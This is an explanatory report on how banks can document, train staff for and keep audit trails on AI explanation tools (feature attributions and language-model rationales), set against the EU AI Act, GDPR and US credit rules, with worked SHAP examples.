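# Documentation, Training and Audit Trails for Human Oversight of AI Explanation Tools in Regulated Work

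## What AI explanation tools are, and which rules require people to oversee them

An AI explanation tool is software that generates an account of why an AI system gave a particular output. Banks, insurers, employers and public bodies use these tools because many of the models that score loan applicants, flag payments or rank job candidates are too complex for people to find the reason for a result by inspecting the model. The law often entitles the person affected to a reason, and it often calls for someone to check the result and have the power to overturn it. That reviewer may have little to rely on except the explanation, and a wrong explanation can lead them to miss the model's mistakes. Records about the tool and training for the people who read its explanations therefore matter.

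### Scores and sentences

Explanation tools come in two kinds. A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it moved the output. In the best-known family of methods, which includes the SHAP method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, the numbers add up:

model's output = average output over the reference data + sum of the inputs' contributions

The reference data is the typical or average case with which the tool compares the current one. Suppose a model puts an applicant's chance of default at 31%, and the average in the reference data is 8%. The tool divides the difference of 23 percentage points among the applicant's characteristics. It might assign +10 to a short credit history, +9 to high card balances, +7 to a missed payment and −3 to a steady income. The three characteristics with positive numbers become the reasons for refusal. If the reference data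 is changed, for example from approved applicants to all applicants, with an average of 15%, the tool has only 16 points to divide. The order of the reasons may then change, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

A written rationale explains an output in sentences, usually written by a language model. It is easier to read, and it can cover material that does not reduce to a row of inputs, such as a customer's letter or a chain of payments. But no equation links the sentences to the computation, so a language model can write a plausible reason regardless of what drove the output. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what did drive the output. Attributions can also be unfaithful, because the effects of two inputs that rise and fall together are hard to separate, but a reviewer can compare their total with the model's output, which is not possible with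 a written rationale.

### One bank, two tools

People use "compliance" to mean either making decisions that the law requires someone to explain, such as refusing credit, or doing the work of a compliance department, such as looking for money laundering. A bank that lends to consumers in the EU and, through a large nationally chartered subsidiary, in the US would do both.

Tool A gives the main reasons for a credit refusal. It comes with a credit-scoring model that the bank buys from a vendor. For each application, it computes a feature attribution and turns the largest contributions into short reasons. A credit officer sees the score and the reasons together, then decides. If the officer refuses credit, the reasons go into the letter to the applicant. In the US, this letter is the adverse action notice, which must state the lender's reasons for the refusal.

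The compliance department uses Tool B, a language model. The bank's monitoring software raises an alert when a payment might be money laundering. An analyst investigates each alert, then escalates or closes it and records why. Tool B reads the file and, if it finds nothing suspicious, proposes closing the alert and drafts the reasons. The analyst edits and signs the draft, or rejects it.

Errors from the two tools come to light in different ways. An applicant who receives a wrong reason from Tool A in the post can complain. But when Tool B's explanation leads an analyst to close an alert that deserved a closer look, neither the customer nor anyone else complains, so the bank's own records may be the only place to find the error.

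### Providers, deployers and overseers

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, attaches its duties to roles, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out in their current wording. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. For Tool A the vendor is the provider and the bank the deployer. Tool B is less tidy. The bank's engineers built it around a language model licensed from an AI company, and the bank runs it under its own name, so the bank is provider and deployer at once. (The AI company has separate duties for the underlying model.)

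A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own trademark on that system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. A bank that rebrands Tool A to match its other software may therefore take on the vendor's documentation duties.

The overseer is the person whom the deployer assigns to check, override or stop the system: the credit officer for Tool A and the analyst for Tool B. (The Act uses "operator" for companies in the supply chain, not for this person.) For high-risk systems, Article 26 requires deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 14 requires providers to build the system so that these people can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system. Under the same article, overseers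 must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, particularly where a system supplies recommendations for a human decision, as both tools do.

Documentation, training and an audit trail make this oversight possible. If an applicant complains in December about the reasons Tool A gave her in March, the documentation shows what the tool should do and where it is known to fail. It includes the instructions for use, which the provider must give deployers, and the fuller technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities. The credit officer's training indicates whether the officer could recognise a bad explanation. The audit trail, which combines the automatic log with the record of human review, shows which version ran, what appeared on the screen and what the officer did about it. Even a flawless log is weak evidence of oversight if the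 officer had never heard of reference data, because it proves little more than that the officer clicked "agree".

### What binds, what advises, and from when

The AI Act has the most detailed rules on oversight, but most of them do not apply yet. The rules concern high-risk AI systems, which are either put to a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring or recruitment, or built into a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device.

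The rules for listed uses were to start on 2 August 2026. In practice they depend on harmonised standards, which are technical norms that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Anyone who follows such a standard is presumed to comply once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the two bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules start only after it confirmed that standards were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of the negotiations, reports that the Parliament and the Council both rejected this mechanism and chose fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses and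 2 August 2028 for product-related systems.

The amending law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old start date.

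So in December 2026, neither the bank nor its vendor has any high-risk duties for Tool A yet. Some systems may remain exempt even after December 2027, because the high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas notes that if one unit was lawfully on the market before that date, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption may not protect Tool A much, because vendors regularly refit credit models, and a refit may raise the question of whether the design has changed.

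One duty in the Act already covers both tools. Providers and deployers must take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy. Before July 2026, the duty was stricter and required them to take measures to ensure a sufficient level.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies alongside the Act. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions, it generally gives the person a right to human intervention. If the bank's credit officer confirms refusals without properly reviewing them, the bank already has a problem under the GDPR, whatever happens in 2027.

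The US federal law relevant to Tool A is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. They entitle a refused applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, with no exemption for models that are hard to explain. They do not require a human overseer, so a lender could automate the whole decision and still comply, provided the reasons were accurate and the decision was otherwise lawful.

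The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on how banks manage their models, *Model Risk Management* (2026), on 17 April together with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The Federal Reserve's number for it is SR 26-2, and American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) notes that it replaces the older SR 11-7. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. It excludes generative AI, so it covers Tool A, a statistical model, but not Tool B. The same bulletin also rescinded a 2021 statement on models in anti-money-laundering systems, which leaves Tool B with less guidance than before.

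On 4 November the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the US government's new term for AI in general. The April principles still govern non-generative models, while the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic ones (OCC, 2026). *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, stresses that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks. A bank therefore cannot breach it, but an examiner may well ask questions drawn from it.

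FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US securities brokers, publishes an annual oversight report that now discusses generative AI. The report describes good practice but adds no obligations to FINRA's binding rules. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI within an organisation, is voluntary, as are the European standards. The European Parliament counted only one of the European standards as finished by October 2026, and it covers providers' quality management.

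| Instrument | Force | Date | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules for listed uses | Binding | From 2 December 2027 | Tool A; probably not Tool B |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules for products | Binding | From 2 August 2028 | Neither |
| EU AI Act, AI literacy duty | Binding | Since 2 February 2025; softer since 27 July 2026 | Both |
| GDPR | Binding | Since 25 May 2018 | Both |
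| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Binding | In force since the 1970s | Tool A |
| US model risk guidance (OCC and others) | Advisory | 17 April 2026 | Tool A |
| Examiner framework (OCC) | Advisory | 4 November 2026 | Mainly Tool B |
| FINRA oversight report | Advisory | December 2025 | Securities brokers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | December 2023 | Either |
| European harmonised standards | Voluntary, with a presumption of compliance | First in October 2026 | Tool A |

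### Why Tool A is high-risk in the EU

Point 5(b) of Annex III lists AI systems for evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons or establishing their credit score. The scoring model behind Tool A plainly fits this description, but it is less obvious that the explanation component does, since it explains a score rather than producing one.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the best available answer. Where several AI components jointly have a material influence on an individual decision, the draft treats them as one system, so that providers cannot escape the rules by splitting a product into parts. The credit officer reads the score and the reasons together before deciding, so the components that produce them form a single high-risk system. A separate program that only turned a final refusal into a letter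 would have a better case for exclusion, because the draft leaves out components that are genuinely separable and do not shape the decision. The draft's examples of systems outside point 5(b) include one that handles complaints after a credit decision.

The Act exempts some systems within the listed uses, such as those that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Tool A does not qualify, because a system that profiles natural persons is always high-risk, and predicting from someone's data whether they will repay is profiling. The credit officer's involvement does not exempt it either. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it cannot change the classification. The Act requires oversight of high-risk systems, and a provider cannot use that oversight as grounds for classifying a system as not high-risk.

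The purpose of the loan matters. The draft counts ordinary loans, mortgages and credit-card limits as essential services, but not premium credit cards, loans for leisure or travel, or credit for trading on margin. A provider that wants to rely on this exclusion must show that its system serves only non-essential products. A system that serves both kinds is high-risk. Scoring a company on its business data is also outside the list. The bank uses Tool A for ordinary personal loans, so none of these exclusions applies.

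### Why Tool B may not be

Tool B is probably exempt. Point 5(b) makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, but the fact that money laundering is a financial crime is not enough to show that the exception covers Tool B.

The Act words the exception differently in two places. Annex III excepts systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". Recital 58, reproduced in the online collection *AI Act Documents*, is narrower and refers to systems provided for by Union law to detect fraud in the offering of financial services. Recitals guide how a law is read but are not themselves rules, and the Commission's draft uses the annex's broader wording. Fraud detection must be the system's main purpose, and the typical case is a tool that spots forged identity papers or doctored income statements.

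The draft explicitly excludes anti-money-laundering systems from the exception, because other EU legislation regulates that work and because it does not concern financial fraud. These systems are still out of scope. They do not need the exception because drafting reasons for closing an alert is not an assessment of anyone's creditworthiness, so they are not on the list to begin with.

This distinction matters when a tool's output is shared between departments of the bank. A fraud detector stays outside point 5(b) even if its results later feed a credit assessment. Under the draft, however, an anti-money-laundering tool may become high-risk if it is functionally linked to credit assessment and also intended for it. If the bank began passing Tool B's summaries to its lending department as evidence of a customer's reliability, Tool B could become high-risk, and the bank, as its provider, would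 then have the same obligations as the vendor has for Tool A.

Point 6 on the list probably does not cover Tool B either. It covers certain systems that law enforcement authorities use, or that others use on their behalf, including for profiling people while detecting crime. According to the European Commission, "on behalf of" covers private bodies to which an authority has outsourced its activities. The bank's analysts also look for crime, but they work through the bank's own alerts to meet its own legal duty.

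This reading is only probable while the Commission's guidelines are still a draft. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, and the Future of Privacy Forum gives August 2027 as the deadline for the final version. If the reading holds, Articles 14 and 26 will not apply to Tool B, and no binding instrument in the table will specifically require the bank to have an analyst check what the language model writes. The bank must still comply with anti-money-laundering law, and it remains responsible for every alert it closes, whether a person or a model drafted the reasons.

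## What the developer must write down for the people who use the tool

The vendor of Tool A must write the instructions for use and the technical documentation, but neither is addressed to the credit officer. The AI Act requires instructions that the bank, as deployer, can understand, so someone at the bank has to adapt the vendor's text for the officer's daily work.

The instructions also bind the bank, because Article 26 requires deployers to use a high-risk system in line with its instructions and to monitor it on that basis. Precise instructions help the officer and let a supervisor check whether the bank complied, which nobody can do if the vendor writes only that officers should use their judgement.

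The vendor cannot easily narrow the tool's purpose in the small print, either. The definition of intended purpose in the text Osborne Clarke marked up also covers what the provider says in promotional and sales materials. If the vendor promises in Tool A's brochure that its reasons are ready to send, sending them is arguably part of the tool's intended purpose, even if the instructions advise checking them first.

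### Article 13(3), item by item

The European Commission's *Article 13*, a page in its online guide to the Act, gives the current list of what instructions for use must contain. The items apply to Tool A as follows.

| Item | What the vendor must supply | What it lets the officer or the bank do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Name and contact details | Report a wrong reason to someone who can fix it |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | Decline to use the tool on, say, a business loan |
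| (b)(ii) | Tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | Know how often to expect a wrong score, and when to expect more |
| (b)(iii) | Foreseeable uses and misuses that put health, safety or rights at risk | Recognise a risky habit, such as sending reasons unread |
| (b)(iv) | The system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output | Know what kind of explanation is on the screen |
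| (b)(v) | Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Look harder at cases where the tool does worse |
| (b)(vi) | Specifications for input data, when appropriate | Spot an application with missing or malformed data |
| (b)(vii) | Information for interpreting the output | Read a score and its reasons correctly |
| (c) | Changes the provider planned in advance | Tell a scheduled update from an unexplained shift |
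| (d) | Human oversight measures | Hold, reverse or stop an output |
| (e) | Hardware, expected lifetime and maintenance | Notice a skipped update |
| (f) | How to collect, store and interpret the logs | Reconstruct a decision later |

Four of these items matter most for explanations. Under (b)(iv), the vendor of Tool A would describe the attribution method, the reference data and the number of reasons shown on screen. This item is required only "where applicable", so a provider whose scoring system has no explanation feature would have nothing to enter, and (b)(iv) does not by itself oblige anyone to build one. That provider would still have to meet Article 13(1), which requires every high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output.

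Item (b)(vii) deals with what the output means. Suppose the screen shows "short credit history, +10". This means the tool attributes 10 percentage points of the gap between the applicant's estimated chance of default and the average to the short credit history. A longer history wouldn't necessarily cut the estimate by 10 points, because it might change the other contributions too. Without guidance, an officer may assume that it would, and could give the applicant bad advice.

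Entry (d) is most useful once the officer suspects that a reason is wrong. It covers the oversight measures that Article 14 requires, including technical features that help deployers interpret output. For Tool A, this means the controls for setting a score aside, keeping a letter back or halting the system. Officers need these controls for effective oversight because they must be able to keep a bad reason out of the letter as well as recognise it.

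Item (f) mostly helps people who come to a case later. A colleague who handles a complaint months after the refusal needs to know which column identifies the reference data that Tool A used on the day of the refusal.

"Accuracy" in (b)(ii) most naturally means the accuracy of the score, so a vendor could report how well Tool A predicts default and leave out how faithful its reasons are. The Commission's draft guidelines support a wider reading because they treat the scoring and explanation components as one system, but Article 13 does not state this explicitly.

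### Two versions of the same entry

A vendor in a hurry might write this for Tool A:

> Tool A uses state-of-the-art explainable AI to provide transparent reasons for every credit decision. Users should interpret these reasons with care and apply their professional judgement. Accuracy may vary.

No officer could do anything differently after reading it. The version below, which uses invented figures, covers the same material in a form an officer could act on.

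> **Explaining output, (b)(iv).** Tool A compares each applicant's estimated chance of default with 8%, the average for 20,000 applicants whom lenders approved in 2025. The screen shows up to four inputs that raised the estimate, largest first. Select "All inputs" to see those that lowered it. **Interpreting output, (b)(vii).** "+10" means that the input accounts for 10 percentage points of the gap between the applicant's estimate and the average. Changing that input would not necessarily lower the estimate by 10 points. If two reasons are within 2 points of each other, do not rely on their order. **Known weakness, (b)(ii) and (iii).** For applicants with less than six months of credit history, the top reason changed in 18 of 100 repeat calculations. Check that reason against the credit file before sending it. **Oversight, (d).** Select "Hold reasons" if a reason conflicts with the application,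 or if the average plus all contributions does not equal the estimate. The letter then waits for a second officer. "Decide differently" sets the score aside and needs no approval. "Suspend" stops Tool A for the whole team. **Logs, (f).** Export the log by application number. The field "ref_ver" identifies the reference data. The log does not show whether the officer opened "All inputs".

For the applicant at 31%, the two largest contributions were +10 for a short credit history and +9 for high card balances. With the vague entry, the officer sees "short credit history" at the top and sends it as the main reason. The usable entry tells the officer that 10 and 9 are too close to rank. If the history is shorter than six months, the officer also has to look at the credit file first. The numbers add up (8 + 10 + 9 + 7 − 3 = 31), so the officer has no reason to hold the letter on that account.

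Vendors have reasons to prefer the vague version. In the usable one, the vendor discloses a failure rate that a competitor's sales staff could quote, and it would have to repeat the test whenever it refits the model. The bank has to pay for the extra minutes officers spend on credit files. Still, a vendor that knows about the failure rate of 18 in 100 and omits it will have trouble arguing that its instructions are complete, as Article 13(2) will require from December 2027.

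### The file that the bank does not get

Article 11 requires the vendor to draw up technical documentation before Tool A goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the system's design and general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data, the risk management system and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. The file must also include the instructions for use and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

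aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, notes that the two documents call for much the same kind of information but have different audiences. The handling of oversight illustrates the difference. The instructions must describe the oversight measures, while Annex IV asks the vendor for an assessment of which measures the system needs. So the bank reads that the top reason is unstable for applicants with short histories, while the file holds the tests behind that sentence and, if the vendor did its job, an argument for why a check by the officer is a sufficient remedy.

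An outsider may not read that argument for a long time. For credit scoring, the Act lets the provider assess its own conformity without an independent body. The provider must keep the file available to authorities for ten years, but the Act gives an ordinary deployer no right to see it.

The bank would be entitled to more from the vendor if it put its own name on Tool A and so became the provider. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, then requires the original vendor to provide enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. A bank that remains a customer has to negotiate for these things.

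Smaller vendors may write a shorter file, with the Annex IV elements in simplified form, but they must then use a form that the Commission is to establish. This concession already covered small and medium-sized enterprises. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, extended it to small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown that category but have fewer than 750 employees. The concession does not cover Article 13, so if the bank buys Tool A from a start-up, its credit officers should get instructions as full as those from a large vendor, though the evidence behind them may be less detailed.

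### When the explanations come from another company

Instead of building both the scoring model and the component that explains it, the vendor might license the explanation component from a specialist firm. The vendor would still be the provider and have to write the instructions, but the specialist would know the method's weaknesses. If the bank bought a model and an explanation tool separately and combined them itself, it could well become the provider of the combined system and need information from both companies.

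Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, may recommend voluntary model terms. The Public Buyers Community (2025) already offers model clauses for public bodies that buy high-risk systems, and a private bank could borrow from these clauses.

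The specialist has to disclose settings, test results and known failures. In return, the specialist needs to run the scoring model on many altered applications, hear about every update and, for some attribution methods, see the model's internal structure. Suppose a refit raises the average estimate from 8% to 11% but the explanation tool keeps the old average. For the applicant at 31%, the tool will then divide 23 points among the inputs instead of 20. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) recommends that agreements cover both information that suppliers must volunteer, such as news of updates, and information that providers may request.

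Schnurr reads Article 25(4) as requiring suppliers to provide only the information a provider needs to meet a specific obligation, so a supplier may refuse broader requests. The vendor of Tool A would therefore do better to ask the specialist for what it needs to complete (b)(vii) than for everything the specialist has on explainability. Schnurr also recommends letting suppliers rule out high-risk uses of their products in advance, unless they knew of such a use and accepted it, but Article 25(4) contains no such exception.

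Trade secrets set another limit. Article 25(5) protects them but mentions only paragraphs 2 and 3. For paragraph 4, the protection comes from a recital, which Schnurr takes to cover information such as source code and model weights. He adds that suppliers may also regard performance figures as sensitive. An officer would want those figures, so a trusted third party could verify the information and keep it confidential. Similarly, a provider that reaches a component over the internet typically cannot see the logs on the supplier's side.

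Free and open-source tools are exempt from the duty to make an agreement, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The best-known software for SHAP attributions is open source, so a vendor that builds on it cannot demand test results from the volunteers who maintain it and has to do the testing itself.

Schnurr lists the information that suppliers might share for risk management, data governance, accuracy, monitoring, incident reporting and logs. He leaves Articles 11, 13 and 14, which cover documentation, instructions and oversight, for later work. His paper belongs to a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported, among others. That support is relevant to how readers weigh his fairly narrow account of what suppliers owe, although CERRE, the think tank behind the series, states that the views are the author's own.

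### Where the format comes from

Researchers proposed standard documents for AI well before the Act. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which record how a dataset was created and what it is suitable for. They modelled these on the datasheets that accompany electronic components. Annex IV uses the word "datasheets" for its description of training data. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, which are short documents on a model's intended uses, evaluation and limitations.

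Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach's explainability fact sheets, from 2020, describe the explanation method, whereas both formats above describe data or models. The fact sheets have five headings: functional, operational, usability, safety and validation. They cover, for example, which models the method works with, who its audience is and whether it always gives the same explanation for the same case. A vendor with a completed fact sheet would have most of the information needed to write (b)(iv) and (b)(vii).

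More recent formats are designed for the Act. *PASTA* (2026) describes compliance cards, which encode the details an algorithm needs to predict whether a system complies, and use case cards, which describe the situation in which people will use the system.

### How complete these documents are in practice

Nobody can yet survey Article 13 instructions, because the duty to write them has not started and developers will give them to customers rather than the public. Researchers have instead studied the voluntary model cards on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them for companies that build on them, but *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) points out that most free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement. If the bank had built Tool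 B on an exempt model, the card might be the only documentation it had.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 of these cards in *AI Transparency Atlas*. More than 90 covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but over 80 had nothing on interpretability, meaning how to understand why the model produces its outputs. Information on usage appeared under 97 different headings, which makes it hard for a buyer to compare two models. Mamirov and colleagues then built a scoring scheme, based partly on Annex IV, that has no entry for interpretability or human oversight.

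Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to convert the existing documentation for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into a standard inventory. The basic identifying fields were complete, but those for limitations and responsible use were often empty. The tool may have caused some of these gaps, since it can miss information that a developer wrote in an unexpected place.

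Popular models seem to be better documented. *Learning From the Best* (2026) includes a close reading of 18 popular model cards, 12 of which had content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. But the median length of these 18 cards was about 1,040 words, compared with fewer than 500 for popular models generally, so the proportion with such content is probably lower in the wider group.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and applications and found that only 1,394 (0.033%) referred to the Act. Many of the rest describe things to which the Act's documentation duties do not apply, so the low share does not prove neglect. In 1,129 of the 1,394, the owner claimed compliance or said who was responsible for it, typically in a sentence or a paragraph, but seldom explained how anyone had achieved it. The entry for Tool A, which appeals to professional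 judgement, is similarly vague.

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß (2025) drew 43 ethical requirements for model documentation from sources that included 26 guidelines and ten model cards, and concluded that developers need more support in meeting them. Across these studies, developers tend to record how to run a model but leave out what a user needs to judge its output. A vendor that has a bank as a customer and a legal duty to meet may do better than a volunteer on a public website, but this is not yet known.

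### Whether anyone will read them

More detailed documentation may not help if nobody reads it. A cautious vendor has an incentive to list every conceivable risk, because a long list protects the vendor in a dispute. But a credit officer with dozens of applications to clear will not search a 60-page file for the paragraph about short credit histories. On this view, more documentation shifts blame to the officer without reducing errors.

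Article 13(2) requires information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear", as well as relevant and comprehensible to deployers, so a vendor cannot comply by giving the bank an excessive amount of documentation. Conciseness and completeness can conflict, and the article does not rank them. But it allows any appropriate digital format, so Tool A could show the warning about short credit histories only for applicants who have them, next to the relevant reason, and leave the test details in a longer document for the bank's model specialists. The vendor would then be choosing what officers see first, and the bank should check that choice before it buys the tool.

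That addresses the complaint about length, but it does not show that officers will read or understand even a short entry. The studies of public cards measured what developers wrote, not what users understood. The bank could easily test this by giving ten officers the usable entry and a few old cases, including one whose contributions do not add up, and counting how many select "Hold reasons".

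## What must be recorded about how explanations are produced and how accurate they are

A vendor can only supply figures like those in Tool A's usable instructions if it has recorded how the tool calculates its explanations and how they performed in tests. When an applicant disputes a reason, the bank will need the same record to work out whether the tool got it wrong. The way the tool calculates its explanations determines most of what the record should contain.

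### How a feature attribution is calculated

SHAP and related methods use a 1953 proposal by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley for dividing a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. In a credit model, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score. The tool starts from the reference data, switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the score changes each time. An input's effect can depend on which inputs the tool has already switched, so the tool averages that effect over every possible order.

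In symbols, the contribution φᵢ of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is its size. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from the reference data. The second bracket is the change in average output when input i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

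If the score is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs, the order makes no difference and the formula shrinks to:

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − reference value)

### One applicant, two main reasons

Suppose a lender uses this score:

score = 600 − 1 × credit utilisation (%) + 6 × years of credit history

Credit utilisation is the share of the card limit that the applicant has used. An applicant with 70% utilisation and 3 years of history scores 600 − 70 + 18 = 548. The pass mark is 580, so the lender refuses the application. Compared with the average applicant, who has 40% utilisation and 9 years of history, utilisation contributes −1 × (70 − 40) = −30 and history contributes 6 × (3 − 9) = −36. The table repeats the calculation for two other groups.

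| Reference data | Average utilisation, history | Average score | Utilisation | History | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40%, 9 years | 614 | −30 | −36 | Short history |
| Approved applicants | 25%, 8 years | 623 | −45 | −30 | High utilisation |
| Applicants just above the pass mark | 48%, 5 years | 582 | −22 | −12 | High utilisation |

Every row adds up to 548 and correctly describes the same model. The first explains why this person scored below the typical applicant, and the second explains why she scored below the typical successful applicant. Suppose she complains that her letter gave short history as the main reason, while a friend with similar finances was told it was utilisation. Nobody can tell from the letters whether the tool malfunctioned or the lender changed the reference data between the two letters. The record therefore has to state who is in the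 reference data, what period it comes from, and which version the tool used on which dates.

With only two inputs, the applicant would still see both reasons, but in a different order. A real model may have 40 inputs, and a letter may have room for only four reasons, so changing the reference data can remove an input from the letter.

US rules allow more than one comparison. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on adverse action notices. Its *Comment for 1002.9* accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants or with the average of those at or slightly above the pass mark, along with any other method that gives substantially similar results. The lender in the example could therefore lawfully use the first or third row. The commentary does not name the average of all approved applicants, so a lender that prefers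 the second row should check, and record, that the resulting reasons are substantially similar to those from one of the other two.

Most credit models are not linear. Suppose the model also deducts 20 points from anyone with utilisation above 50% and less than 5 years of history. The applicant now scores 528, which is 86 points below the average applicant. If the tool switches utilisation first, the score falls by 30 points at that step and by 56 at the history step, because the deduction applies only once both inputs have been switched. If it switches history first, the score falls by 36 points for history and 50 for utilisation. Averaging the two orders gives −40 for utilisation and −46 for history, so the two inputs share the deduction equally. However, cutting utilisation to 40% would raise the applicant's score by 50 points, 10 more than the tool attributes to utilisation.

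### What else belongs in the record

The record for a feature attribution needs at least the following entries.

| Entry | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Method and version | The explanation method, the versions of its software and of the scoring model, and any random settings |
| Reference data | The group, its size and dates, and whether the tool uses a sample or a single average case |
| Filling-in rule | How the tool chooses values for the inputs it has not yet switched |
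| Scale | Whether contributions are in score points, percentage points or another unit |
| Grouping | Which inputs share one reason in the letter |
| Stability | How often the top reasons change on a repeat run or after a tiny change to the application |
| Agreement | How often a second method gives a different top reason |
| Faithfulness | The tests, the cases used and the results |
| Known failures | Kinds of applicants or inputs for which the reasons are unreliable, and what the officer should do |

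Random settings matter because the full formula takes a lot of computation. With 30 inputs, there are more than a billion sets to evaluate. Some tools get an exact answer by exploiting the structure of particular models. Others evaluate a random sample of sets, so two runs on the same applicant can differ. If the vendor records the number of samples and the starting value of the random number generator, a colleague can reproduce the result a year later.

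The rule for filling in missing inputs is easy to overlook. A tool that draws each missing input separately from the reference data can create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The model was not trained on such people, so its scores for them may be meaningless. Drawing only values that fit the applicant's known ones avoids this problem, but it can attribute influence to an input the model does not use, merely because that input is correlated with one it does use.

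Grouping inputs can change the main reason given for a decision even when the calculation stays the same. Suppose three inputs about card balances contribute −12 each and short history contributes −30. If the lender lists the inputs separately, short history is the main reason. If it combines the three into "card balances too high", their total of −36 makes balances the main reason. Either choice is defensible if the lender made it before seeing the application.

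Stability can be tested in two ways. Repeating the calculation on an unchanged application measures the randomness in the tool. Changing the application slightly, say from 70% utilisation to 71%, measures how much the explanation responds to small changes in the input. In the linear score, this change moves the contribution from −30 to −31, so a jump to −60 would suggest a fault in the tool. In a model with a threshold at 71%, however, the same jump could accurately reflect an abrupt change in the score. A tester who finds instability therefore has to check the score as well as the reasons before deciding whether it comes from the tool or the model.

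### When two methods give different reasons

Lenders also use explanation methods other than SHAP. *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), describes two. LIME makes small changes to a loan application, measures how the output changes, and fits a simpler model to the results. A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision.

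Explanation methods often give different answers. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% said they met the problem in their daily work. The researchers then measured disagreement by checking, for example, whether two methods pick the same top inputs, put them in the same order and give them the same sign. They compared six methods on data that included German loan applicants, and the methods often disagreed. Practitioners mostly resolved disagreements with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

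A year later, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more about them, which gives the developer control over how much the methods disagree. This could leave a bank with fewer conflicting explanations to account for. It also makes agreement weaker evidence that explanations are faithful, because training for agreement will produce it whether or not the explanations become more faithful.

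Even without such training, agreement is hard to interpret. Methods can agree because they share a flaw, and sound methods can disagree because they measure different things, as happened with the different reference groups. The main danger is that a lender will choose between methods case by case. A bank could run five methods on each refusal, send whichever reasons look least likely to provoke a complaint, and still have a valid calculation behind every letter. A reviewer can detect this practice if the record shows which method the bank chose, when and why.

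### Testing whether an attribution is faithful

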